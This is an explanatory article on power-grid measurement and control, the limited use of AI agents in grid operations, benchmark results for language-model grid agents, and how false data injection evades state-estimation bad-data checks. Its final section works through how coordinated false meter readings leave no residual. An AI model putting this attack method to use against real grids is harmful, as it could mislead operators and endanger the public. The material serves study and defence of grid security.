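# AI agents in power-grid management: how false sensor data could lead to cascading failures

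## How a power grid is measured and controlled

A power grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers and switches that carries electricity from power stations to the people who use it. The staff who run it work in a control centre, often far from the equipment, and learn its condition almost entirely through measurements. Some grid companies are beginning to use AI agents for this work. These agents are software that can choose an operating action and start it, and they also depend on measurements. If the measurements are false, an action that looks correct in the control centre can overload equipment. When that equipment disconnects, its load shifts to other equipment, which may disconnect in turn. Engineers call this a cascading failure. Whether one false reading could cause one depends on which devices act on which data, and how fast.

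### Generation, transmission and distribution

Generators in large power stations produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise it to 230,000 volts or more for the transmission network, which carries bulk power over long distances, because high voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. Near towns, other transformers lower the voltage for the distribution network, which delivers power to homes and shops. These North American figures come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the two governments' inquiry into an outage in an area with some 50 million people.

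Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. In 2004 the Task Force wrote that nobody could store electricity economically in large quantities. Grid batteries have since made that statement outdated, but a battery, like any other source, has to deliver power at the moment it is needed, so supply and demand must still balance.

Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. It is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 hertz in Europe. All the conventional generators on an interconnected grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that sets North American reliability standards, compares the whole system to a single large machine. If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy is drawn from the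 spinning machines, which slow down, and frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, frequency rises. Small changes in frequency are normal, but large ones can damage turbine blades.

Frequency settles to the same value across the grid, but voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at a point, differs from place to place. Keeping voltage up requires reactive power, the energy that builds the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power travels only short distances under heavy load, so distant sources are little help to a city that runs short. Voltage can collapse uncontrollably if it falls too low, or break through insulation and arc if it climbs too high.

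A line rating is the most power a line may carry. Current heats a line, making it stretch and sag, and a sagging line can touch a tree and short-circuit. Operators usually work with two ratings, one for normal running and a higher one for emergencies. They have no valve to steer the flow, which divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance (the opposition each path offers to alternating current). If 90 megawatts (MW) can take two routes and one has twice the impedance of the other, 60 MW takes the lower-impedance route and 30 MW takes the other. Operators therefore relieve an overloaded line mainly by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others.

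### From a sensor to the control centre and back

At a substation, a current transformer produces a small copy of the current in a transmission line, in fixed proportion, that instruments can handle. A converter turns the copy into a number, and a cabinet of electronics called a remote terminal unit stores that number for the control centre. The control centre collects it through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that brings in measurements and sends out commands. According to the National Academies' *Analytic Research Foundations for the Next-Generation Electric Grid* (2016), most SCADA systems request readings from each unit about every four seconds, and the faster ones every two.

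Measurements that arrive together were taken at different times, because SCADA collects them in sequence, and they often have no time stamp from the point of measurement. If a line disconnects halfway through a scan, the control centre can receive some values from before the event and some from after. Newer instruments called phasor measurement units, which supplement SCADA, avoid this problem by taking their time from satellites and reporting 30 or more samples a second.

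Readings also go wrong because of poor calibration, a failing instrument or a lost connection. Control centres therefore run state estimation, a calculation that turns many noisy measurements into one best estimate of voltages and flows across the grid. It uses more measurements than it strictly needs and finds the grid condition that fits them best. Suppose three lines meet at a substation that serves no customers, and meters show 100 MW coming in on one line and 60 MW and 40 MW going out on the others. These readings are consistent. If the 60 MW reading changed to 75 MW, they could not all be true, and statistical tests known as bad-data detection could flag a suspect reading. False readings that agree with one another are harder to detect.

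*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, lists three uses for the estimate: giving load and generation at every location, standing in for failed meters, and supplying the starting case for further studies. The most important of those studies is contingency analysis. Starting from the estimate, a program simulates the loss of one component at a time, recalculates the flows and checks them against the limits on lines and voltages. The operator's screen shows the SCADA values, the alarms, the estimate and the contingencies that would break a limit. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, which gives the operator a great deal to read.

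Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024), in *Digital Twin + AI*, describe the control-room routine as a sequence of measurement, a check for abnormal values, contingency analysis, recommended remedies, action and verification. The steps between measurement and action use only numbers derived from the grid, so an error that remains after state estimation can pass through all of them and cause a wrong action on real equipment.

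Commands follow the same path as measurements, in reverse. When an operator orders a circuit breaker (a heavy switch that can interrupt a line) to open, SCADA carries the order to the remote terminal unit in the substation, which operates the breaker. A power station more often receives a set point, such as a target output or voltage, and its own controls adjust the equipment to meet it. The operator receives confirmation as a measurement of the breaker's new status, usually over the same SCADA channel that carried the order. Anyone able to falsify readings on that channel might therefore be able to falsify the confirmation.

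### What acts at each timescale

| Time after a change | What acts | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second to seconds | Protection relays | Current, voltage or frequency at the device |
| Up to about a minute | Generator governors | Local frequency or speed |
| Recalculated every few seconds, with effect over minutes | Automatic generation control | Frequency and border flows, through SCADA |
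| Minutes | Operators and dispatch software | State estimate, alarms, contingency analysis |
| Tens of minutes to hours | Planners and schedulers | Forecasts, planned outages, studies |

A protection relay is a device that automatically disconnects equipment when the current, voltage or frequency it measures at its own location leaves a set range. Some relays also use signals from the far end of a line to improve the decision, as the National Academies note, but none needs an instruction from the control centre. A false SCADA value on an operator's screen does not change a relay's own measurement, so relays are a real safeguard. Their protection is narrow, however, because when a relay disconnects an overloaded line to protect it, the power that line was carrying moves at once to the remaining lines.

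Some relays respond to frequency instead. If it falls far enough, they disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or less to save the rest of the system. Governors should have responded before then. A governor is a generator's speed control, and it raises output when frequency drops, also using a local measurement. Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 hertz.

That job belongs to automatic generation control (AGC), a program in the control centre that adjusts selected generators. AGC, unlike the governors and relays, depends on SCADA. Each balancing area, the territory within which one operator matches supply to demand, calculates its area control error. Leaving out small corrections, NERC gives this as

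ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

where NI_A is the actual net flow out of the area, NI_S the scheduled flow, F_A and F_S the actual and scheduled frequency, and B a negative number that fixes the area's share in supporting frequency, in MW per 0.1 hertz. In NERC's worked example, an area has bought 300 MW but 310 MW is flowing in, frequency is 60.01 hertz and B is −50. Inward flow counts as negative, so the error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, which comes to −10 + 5, or −5 MW. The area should be generating 5 MW more.

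Suppose the border meter reads 320 MW instead of 310 MW. The same formula then gives −15 MW, and AGC can call for 10 MW that isn't needed. Neighbouring areas take their readings from one agreed meter at each border, so the neighbour's program would make the opposite error and call for 10 MW less. The two errors would roughly cancel in total supply, so frequency would hardly change, but the real flow across the border would drift from its schedule. An error of 10 MW is trivial on a large grid, and operators correct for such errors by comparing these meters with separate hourly readings. Still, the example shows that even a simple program without any learning will act on a wrong number.

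AGC repeats its calculation at least every six seconds, but generators take time to change their output, and NERC puts the timescale of this kind of control at one to ten minutes. Human operators work on about the same timescale. Cassiadoro and colleagues cite response times that range from immediate for a breach of limits that protect a whole interconnection, to five minutes for a severe frequency deviation, to thirty minutes for some voltage limits. Operators can change the output of generators, switch lines or other equipment in and out, or adjust demand, disconnecting customers as a last resort. Schedulers work further ahead, lining up reserves for the coming hours and deciding which equipment can safely go out of service for repair.

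### N−1 security

Because equipment can fail without warning, the N−1 rule requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component without overload or collapse. N is the number of components in service.

Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, feed a town that draws 120 MW. Each line carries 60 MW, well within its rating. If one line fails, however, the other must carry all 120 MW, which is 20 MW over its rating, so the grid is insecure even while both lines are working. At a demand of 90 MW the grid would be secure, because either line could supply the town alone. It would also be secure at 120 MW if each line had an emergency rating of, say, 125 MW for half an hour. The surviving line could then carry the full load for that long while operators started a local generator or reduced demand.

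Real contingency analysis repeats this arithmetic for many components, and its result is only as good as the estimate it starts from. If false data made the town's 120 MW look like 90 MW, the program would wrongly report that the grid was secure, even though its arithmetic was correct.

### Why distribution is harder to observe

Transmission networks are meshed, meaning power can usually reach a substation by several routes. They also have many instruments, and state estimation relies on the overlap between their measurements. For example, the flow leaving one substation should match the flow arriving at the next, apart from losses.

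Most distribution networks are largely radial, with lines branching out from a substation and one normal path to each customer. Power used to flow only outward, so utilities could manage with few instruments beyond the substation. Choi and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory describe distribution as the part of the grid "where measurement lacks" and where modelling is difficult.

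Distributed energy resources (DERs) have made this gap more serious. A DER is a small generator, battery or controllable load connected to the local network, such as rooftop solar or a car charger that the utility can turn down. On a sunny afternoon, a street may send power back towards the substation, so utilities can no longer assume that power flows only towards customers. Many of these devices belong to customers, and the utility may have no direct measurement of what they are doing. Their data often reach the utility through a cloud service run by the manufacturer or by an aggregator, which manages many small devices as a group.

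Smart meters fill part of the gap. They record energy use, and in many cases voltage, at the customer's premises. Utilities usually collect the readings through advanced metering infrastructure (AMI), a separate channel from SCADA. The readings tend to arrive too late for second-by-second control, but their independence may matter more than their speed, because where instruments are few, an operator has little else that could reveal a false value.

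### What counts as an AI agent

Control rooms have used automation for decades, and much of it acts without human approval. An AI agent is automation software that reads data, uses a learned model to choose an action and can start that action through a tool or control interface. A learned model's behaviour comes from training on examples or from trial and error in simulation, rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

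By that definition, a relay is not an agent, since it compares a measurement with fixed settings. Nor is AGC, which follows a formula. Conventional dispatch software may search through millions of combinations, but engineers have specified the objective and the constraints. A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's demand has a learned model but cannot act on the grid. Choi and colleagues propose an assistant that would use generative AI to suggest remedies and a simulated copy of the grid to test them. It is not an agent either, because in their design the "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". It would become one if it were allowed to send the command itself. In practice the boundary is less clear, because an operator under time pressure may approve whatever the assistant suggests.

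The effect of a false reading depends partly on whether it reaches a relay or an agent that uses a learned model. An engineer can work out from a relay's settings how it will respond to a given current reading, true or false. A learned model's response to an unfamiliar combination of readings is harder to predict, and testing covers only the combinations that somebody thought to try. A relay typically disconnects the equipment it protects, whereas an agent can do whatever its interface permits, which might mean changing the output of one battery or operating every remotely controlled switch in a district.

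## What AI agents do in grid operations today

As of late 2026, AI on working grids mostly forecasts demand, sorts information and advises people. Some software operates grid equipment without human approval, but the established kind follows rules that engineers wrote. Language-model agents, which plan their steps in text and call other programs to carry them out, are used in practice mainly in planning offices. In the control-room projects that utilities and laboratories have announced, a person still makes the decisions.

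### Four levels of authority

Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article on AI in network operation, distinguishes software that can only read data from software that can also write it. This distinction is a better guide to what a system may do than the word "agent". In 2020, the German engineering society VDE described six levels of autonomy for grid operation, from manual control to full automation. Four levels are enough to sort current uses: forecasting and alarm triage, advice to operators, actions that wait for approval, and actions that need none.

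Forecasting has the least authority, because a forecast does not affect the grid until someone uses it to schedule generation. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) also lists ranking maintenance work as a current use. Alarm triage, in which software groups the alarms from a disturbance by likely cause, is less mature. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024) discusses it as a possible use of generative AI.

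In April 2026, Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities, and 38%, or about 23 companies, said they were piloting or deploying agentic AI, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. The figure doesn't show how much authority utilities have given agents, such as whether they can operate switches, because it combines trials with full use and comes from a survey about resilience to storms and other hazards. In that survey, the most mature uses of AI were jobs such as inspecting equipment and managing outages.

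The most concrete control-room project is designed to advise operators. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science and energy. In one of them, according to POWER magazine, Siemens Energy is working with the Orlando Utilities Commission, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Virginia on topology control, which means switching grid components to move power away from congested lines. The software will generate switching options and rank them by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. The project is titled "Autonomous Topology Control at Scale", but its first phase will produce only an open-source prototype for comparison with conventional methods, and operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it.

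EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, won another Genesis award for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems. Several university teams will use theirs to study extreme weather, attacks on grid-facing AI and the safety limits needed for live operation. Nearly all Genesis awards fund Phase I, which tests whether an approach works.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is developing decision aids for grid operators with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its announcement, republished by AZoM, describes tests in the laboratory's own research operations centre but gives no results. It lists possible uses such as planning power shutoffs during wildfires. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of grid physics, which PNNL hopes will reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes make. In Germany, the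 Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST has presented a control-room agent that runs fixed analysis tools, but in its pilots it can only read grid data. Haufe concludes that the tool, though called an agent, is in practice an assistant.

Planning offices have gone further because engineers there have time to catch mistakes. Duke Energy uses AWS agents for parts of its interconnection studies, which establish whether the grid can accept a new power station or large customer. Conventional software still runs the simulations, and engineers make the decisions. AWS, which sells the agents, claims they cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. A German distribution company is piloting tools with write access. One requests missing documents, and another copies details from scanned plans into the planning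 data, which staff then check.

The clearest example of an agent whose actions wait for approval is a research prototype. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a language model connected to a computer model of the Greek transmission network. An operator must approve one type of outage simulation and two types of forecast before they run. This approval only starts a calculation and does not operate breakers on the actual grid.

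At the highest level, automation is common but learned models are rare. Some distribution utilities use FLISR, a system that locates a fault, opens switches around it and restores other customers by a different route. T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* reports that only 12% of utilities have fully deployed such systems, based on a survey of 141 industry professionals. S&C Electric, which supplies grid equipment, commissioned the survey. FLISR that follows engineered rules isn't an AI agent in the sense used here.

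None of these projects gives a learned model authority to switch transmission lines by itself. The closest system adjusts electricity demand instead. In a British pilot in December 2025, software from Emerald AI cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute during simulated grid strain. The claim comes from *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), a press release from National Grid Partners, which is an investor in Emerald AI. The release leaves open whether a person approved the reduction.

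### How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses an action

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019, made grid control a standard problem for this method. Entrants submit a program that has to keep a simulated grid running, often by changing how lines connect inside substations. This reroutes power and can relieve an overloaded line without new equipment.

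Other agents adjust generators instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) presents one trained to limit cascades that come in stages, such as when an earthquake breaks one line and an aftershock breaks another.

1. The agent receives the loading of the lines as a share of their limits, along with the power, voltage and voltage angle at every bus (a point where lines, generators and loads meet).
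2. A neural network turns those values into one number per generator, which sets the generator's output as a fraction of its capacity.
3. The simulator recalculates the flows, removes overloaded lines and looks for islands, which are parts of the grid that have lost their connection to the rest. It compares generation with demand in each island to decide which ones survive.
4. The simulator returns a reward, and the next stage begins.

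With the constants that Meng and colleagues chose, the reward is

R = −c·(generation cost) − 2000·(P_lost/P_total) + 1000·S + 2000·W·(P_served/P_total)^1.7

where c is a small constant and each P is an amount of demand. S is 1 if the simulator finds a valid power flow for at least half of the islands, and W is 1 if the agent wins the episode. Otherwise they are zero. Suppose the agent wins but a fifth of demand loses supply in the final stage. Leaving out generation cost, it earns −400 + 1,000 + 1,369, or about 1,970. Keeping everybody supplied would have earned 3,000. These numbers express a human judgement about how much a lost customer matters, and the agent has no other objective.

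During training, a second neural network estimates the total future reward of each action, and the program adjusts the first network towards actions with higher estimates. Meng and colleagues trained agents for two standard test grids over 300 episodes each, then ran 1,000 more as test episodes. The agents won 95.5% of the test episodes on the 14-bus grid and 97.8% on the 118-bus grid.

A much simpler strategy did almost as well on the larger grid. Always running every generator at half its capacity won 97.0% of episodes, and the agent's lead of 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 episodes could be due to chance. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the agent's actions resembled one another, so it may have learned little more than a good fixed setting. On the smaller grid, the agent beat the best fixed setting by 2.2 points. The method works in the simulator, but the evidence that learning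 improved on a simple rule is weak. On a real grid, relays could also disconnect lines before the generators had finished responding to the agent.

### How a language-model agent handles a request

A language model takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it call tools, such as a program that calculates power flows. The model chooses the tool and its inputs, and the tool does the arithmetic. Grid researchers favour this division of work because language models are unreliable at long calculations.

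*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind built at Argonne National Laboratory. When a user asks it to raise the load at bus 10 to 50 MW, the model identifies the bus and the new value and retrieves the current state of the simulated grid. It then calls an optimal power flow program, which finds the cheapest generation that respects the grid's limits. Software checks the result, and the model writes a summary. If the user next asks which outages would be most serious, a second agent takes over, using the same stored grid state.

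A sample run in the paper shows a weakness in those checks. The tools reported 4,242 MW of demand but only 3,868.4 MW of generation, leaving 373.6 MW unexplained, yet the automatic check scored the solution 7.2 out of 10. The model's written reply listed no violations of voltage or line limits. A hurried operator could easily have stopped reading there and missed the later part of the reply, which mentioned the gap, suggested a reporting mismatch as one cause and recommended checking the load figures.

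GridMind only answers questions. The Greek prototype can respond to a request by proposing an action, but it does not carry the action out. An operator might ask, for example, what would happen if a certain line failed at a certain hour.

1. The language model returns a structured command that names the outage simulator, the line and the hour. It cannot run the simulator itself.
2. Software outside the model checks that the tool is one of nine permitted ones and that the inputs are valid.
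3. Because this simulation needs approval, the software holds the command and shows the operator a prompt. An approval covers that one command with those inputs, and by default the operator has 300 seconds to give it.
4. After approval, a conventional solver calculates the flows and voltages.
5. The software inserts the solver's numbers into the answer, so that the model cannot misquote them.

A command to open a real breaker could follow the same route if someone added a suitable tool to the list. The command would then have to pass the checks in the second and third steps before reaching the grid. A later section examines how much those checks can catch.

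The prototype models the grid only roughly. It divides the measured total demand equally among 20 loads, and the total for each type of generation equally among the plants of that type. Real demand is never that even, so the simulated flows can differ greatly from the real ones. This matters little for testing how the agent handles requests, but it would matter a lot if anyone acted on the answers.

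### How well language-model agents perform

AI agents do well on routine requests. Jin and colleagues report that all six models they tried solved the 118-bus power-flow problem every time, although this mostly required calling the right program. In the Greek study, Mistral-Nemo, a small model that the researchers ran on their own computer, chose the right tool with the right main inputs in 96.5% of runs and completed 93.7% of tasks. Many of the requests in that test came from the same templates.

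Results are less consistent when the agent has to decide what to investigate. Jin and colleagues asked six models for the five most critical lines on the 118-bus grid. Five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and reported 165%. They attribute this to differences between the models but had no reference answer, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 Mini made an error or the other five missed the worst case. A conventional program could have supplied a reference answer by simulating all 186 single outages.

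*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find the worst double outages on a 39-bus test grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers, so there are 1,035 ways to lose two at once. An agent could simulate only 80 of these and then had to report the 20 it judged worst. Mylonas and colleagues computed the right answers, repeated the test under eight operating conditions, and compared four language models with simple scripts.

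| Method | True worst 20 found and reported (average) | Severity of worst outage simulated (true worst = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Script: pick pairs of heavily loaded lines | 10.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 96% |
| Script: mix three ranking methods | 4.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.6 | 90% |
| Script: pick at random | 1.6 | 93% |
| Command-R | 0.4 | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.3 | 83% |

The best script simply tries the outages that remove the most heavily loaded lines. GPT-5.5 had a tool that gave it the same ranking, yet it found only six of the worst 20 outages on average, and its score varied widely between operating conditions. Every method looks good in the right-hand column because even random picks came within 7% of the worst severity. Command-R simulated several severe cases but usually failed to submit a report, so most of its findings earned no credit.

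None of the four language models tried to fix the problems they found, although they had a tool for adjusting generators. A script that used the tool reduced the average severity of the worst 20 outages by 7.7%. The test covers one small grid and does not account for voltage, and newer models may score higher. The result still matters because the purpose of N−1 analysis is to avoid missing a dangerous outage. Mistral-Nemo completed 93.7% of tasks in the Greek study but came last here, so success at fetching data and running a named simulation is weak evidence that an agent can search for dangerous outages.

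*PowerBench* (2026) found that several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with analysis across several. Disturbances on a real grid usually involve many devices at once. Many of the failures came after the model had retrieved the evidence it needed, so better access to data would not have prevented them. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) describe a companion test suite for dynamic studies, which simulate how a grid behaves in the moments after a disturbance.

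### Why operators want agents, and why they hesitate

Control rooms have more information than people can examine. Choi, Jain and colleagues estimate that about 140 US transmission control centres, counting backups, process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the Genesis Mission summit that uncertainty about demand and weather can produce billions of plausible scenarios, of which operators analyse only a few. His teams train models on grid data to estimate power flows without solving each case from scratch, and he claims speedups of up to a thousandfold. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reports an Argonne official's claim in November 2026 that a new model had run calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Both figures are for calculation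 speed, which would help a human operator as much as an agent.

Utilities also have a financial reason to use AI. New lines take years to build, and E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* reports that many utilities see optimisation software as a quicker way to get more from their existing network.

Language-model agents are far too slow to respond to the fastest changes in demand on the grid. Large data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds, while answering one contingency question in the GridMind tests took between 25 and 93 seconds. Relays and other local controls have to handle the first moments of such an event, and an agent can help in the minutes that follow. Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, argues that people need automated tools to cope with these rapid changes, and he describes tools that sort information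 so that a person can decide.

Utilities are adopting AI slowly. In the National Grid Partners survey, 84% of organisations needed more than a year to take a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024. Respondents blamed a shortage of staff with AI skills and the industry's cautious culture. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, a report by Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative on a meeting of US and European utility organisations, lists trusted data, validation and regulators' confidence as further conditions for adoption. New York's regulators have also warned of new risks to critical infrastructure, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

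Auditing is a more specific obstacle. One expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, unsupported by a survey, but the gap would be serious for any agent with authority over equipment. If an agent opened the wrong breaker, investigators would need the exact readings it had received at that moment to tell whether it had made a bad decision or responded sensibly to false data.

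## How false measurements pass the standard data checks

Bad-data detection is good at catching a single wrong reading, because that reading disagrees with the others, but it misses a set of false readings that agree with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved this for linear state estimation in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and can be illustrated with a three-bus grid.

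### From readings to an estimate

The linear model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown numbers that determine the state of the grid, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H has one row for each meter, and multiplying that row by x gives the reading the meter would show if it had no error. The entries of H depend on how the lines connect and on their impedances.

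Engineers call this the DC power-flow model, although it describes an alternating-current grid. It ignores losses and reactive power and treats all voltages as equal in size. This leaves only the voltage angles unknown, which measure how far the alternating wave at one bus runs ahead of the wave at another. The flow on a line is the difference in angle between its two ends divided by the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance.

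In an example grid, a generator at bus 1 produces 180 MW, and customers draw 30 MW at bus 2 and 150 MW at bus 3. Three lines of equal reactance connect the buses in a triangle. The flows are then 70 MW from bus 1 to bus 2, 110 MW from bus 1 to bus 3, and 40 MW from bus 2 to bus 3. Six meters measure the three flows, the generator and the two loads, each with a standard error of 2 MW.

Two numbers describe the state of this grid. Let x₂ be the angle difference between buses 1 and 2, and x₃ the difference between buses 1 and 3, in units chosen so that one unit drives 1 MW along a line. Perfect meters would then read:

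- line 1–2: x₂
- line 1–3: x₃
- line 2–3: x₃ − x₂
- generator: x₂ + x₃
- load at bus 2: 2x₂ − x₃
- load at bus 3: 2x₃ − x₂

These expressions are the six rows of H, and the true state is x₂ = 70, x₃ = 110.

Two readings would be enough to find two unknowns, so the other four act as a check. To find the best fit to all six, the estimator takes the gap between each reading and its predicted value, divides it by that meter's standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. The state with the smallest total is the weighted least-squares estimate,

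x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix that holds 1/σᵢ² for each meter and σᵢ is the meter's standard error. An accurate meter therefore counts for more than a poor one.

### Two tests on the residual

The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the best estimate cannot explain. The chi-square test condenses it into one number:

J = Σ(rᵢ/σᵢ)²

If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, which for the triangle is 6 − 2 = 4. With only ordinary meter error, J then averages 4, and a control centre that set its alarm at 13.3 would get a false alarm in 1% of scans.

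A high J shows that something is wrong but not where. To find the bad reading, engineers divide each residual by the standard deviation that ordinary meter error would give it. If the biggest result, called the largest normalised residual, exceeds a threshold, often 3 or 4, the software removes the corresponding reading and estimates again. This routine dates from 1970, according to *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), the longer journal version of the 2009 paper.

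The table shows the results of both tests on the triangle. It leaves out ordinary meter error, so any residual comes from the falsification alone. All values are in MW except the normalised residuals and J.

| Meter | Correct reading | One false reading | Estimate from that set | Normalised residual | Five false readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1–2 | 70 | 70 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Line 1–3 | 110 | **90** | 106.7 | 9.1 | 90 |
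| Line 2–3 | 40 | 40 | 38.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Generator | 180 | 180 | 175.0 | 3.5 | 180 |
| Load at bus 2 | 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 90 |
| Load at bus 3 | 150 | 150 | 145.0 | 3.5 | 90 |
| J | 0 | 83.3 | | | 0 |

Changing the line 1–3 reading from 110 to 90 MW gives a J of about 83, far above the threshold of 13.3. The false reading has the largest normalised residual, so the software removes it. The other five readings then agree exactly, and the estimate for line 1–3 returns to 110 MW.

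### A falsification that leaves no trace in the residual

The last column of the table shows a much larger falsification, with five of the six readings wrong, and J is zero. Liu, Ning and Reiter explain why. Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The new estimate is

x̂_bad = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

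(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The estimate has moved by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes, but no entry of the residual has changed. A stricter threshold would not help, and neither would the largest normalised residual, because both tests use only the residual. If the original readings contained ordinary meter error, the false set contains the same error and gives the same J.

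In the triangle, c raises x₂ by 20 and lowers x₃ by 20. The false readings match a possible state of the grid in which each load draws 90 MW and no power flows between buses 2 and 3. They pass the residual tests because those tests check only whether some state of the grid could have produced the readings. Total demand is still 180 MW, so the generator's correct reading is consistent with the false ones. If line 1–3 were rated at 100 MW, it would be overloaded by 10 MW while the estimate showed 10 MW to spare.

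Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that control of any m − n + 1 meters is always enough to falsify the estimate undetected, which means any five in the triangle. Four are never enough there, because the two remaining correct readings would fix both unknowns. Larger grids can be easier targets. In the 2009 study's 300-bus test grid, which has 1,122 meters, 10 well-chosen meters were enough in most cases to put a specific error into one state variable, although the general guarantee would need more than 800. Changing the angle at one bus affects only the readings on and around that bus, so the attacker can leave distant meters alone. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) also notes that such a falsification usually needs many coordinated changes, but that some network layouts need only a few.

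A false reading that doesn't quite fit the others can also pass if the error is small. In the triangle, a 7 MW error on line 1–3 alone gives a J of about 10, which is below the threshold, but it moves the estimate for that line by only 1.2 MW. The 2011 paper shows how an attacker could increase the error by adding a small inconsistency, which the check tolerates, to a consistent falsification. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) describes certain large changes in the state that barely alter the readings, so ordinary meter error can hide them.

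### What an attacker would need

The 2009 result assumes that the attacker knows H and can alter the chosen readings before they reach the estimator. Both conditions are hard to meet. H changes whenever a line fails or is taken out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations. The 2009 paper warned of catastrophic consequences, but the 2011 version added that the harm depends on how operators use the estimate and that experienced staff might notice something odd.

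Later researchers mostly questioned the first condition. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a review of the field, describes several such studies. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad argued that a realistic attacker would have incomplete information, for example about which breakers are open. Bi and Zhang determined when partial knowledge of the layout is enough, and Esmalifalak and colleagues studied attackers with no prior knowledge of it. *Can Attackers with Limited Information Exploit Historical Data* (2017) considers an attacker who knows one part of the network and has past readings from it. In *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (2021), Higgins, Zhang and colleagues claimed that an attacker could infer the layout and line parameters from power-flow data alone.

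Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, dispute that last claim, saying the method also needs voltage data. They set out exactly what an outsider must know to evade the residual test in the linear model when the only meters measure line flows. In that case, the test can detect false data only by checking flows around loops in the network. The triangle has one loop, and because its lines have equal reactance, the flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 must add up to the flow on line 1–3 (70 + 40 = 110). An attacker who knew every such relation could produce any undetectable falsification without knowing anything else about the grid. Li and colleagues recovered most of this information from simulated flow readings. On a 118-bus grid, their results matched the true relations by more than 99% when measurement noise was below about 6%, and by 91% at 10% noise.

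Real grids follow the nonlinear AC equations, so the model becomes z = h(x) + e and the estimator must solve it by repeated approximation. A falsification designed for the linear model may leave a visible residual in the AC model. But Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the AC residual still measures only how far the readings lie from the nearest physically possible set. Readings close enough to such a set will pass, whatever the attacker knew and however they produced them. In simulation, Xiao and Weng generated such readings from past data and the general form of the AC equations. Li and colleagues say it is still unknown whether anyone could learn the full loop structure of an AC grid from its readings alone.

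In *GenAI-FDIA*, Razzaque and Hira (2026) tested 20 generative models on small grids and found that false data passed the data checks less often when the models had less information about the grid's layout. The 54 measurements on their 14-bus grid can change in 54 independent directions, but only 13 of those directions leave no residual, so random tampering would almost certainly leave a residual.

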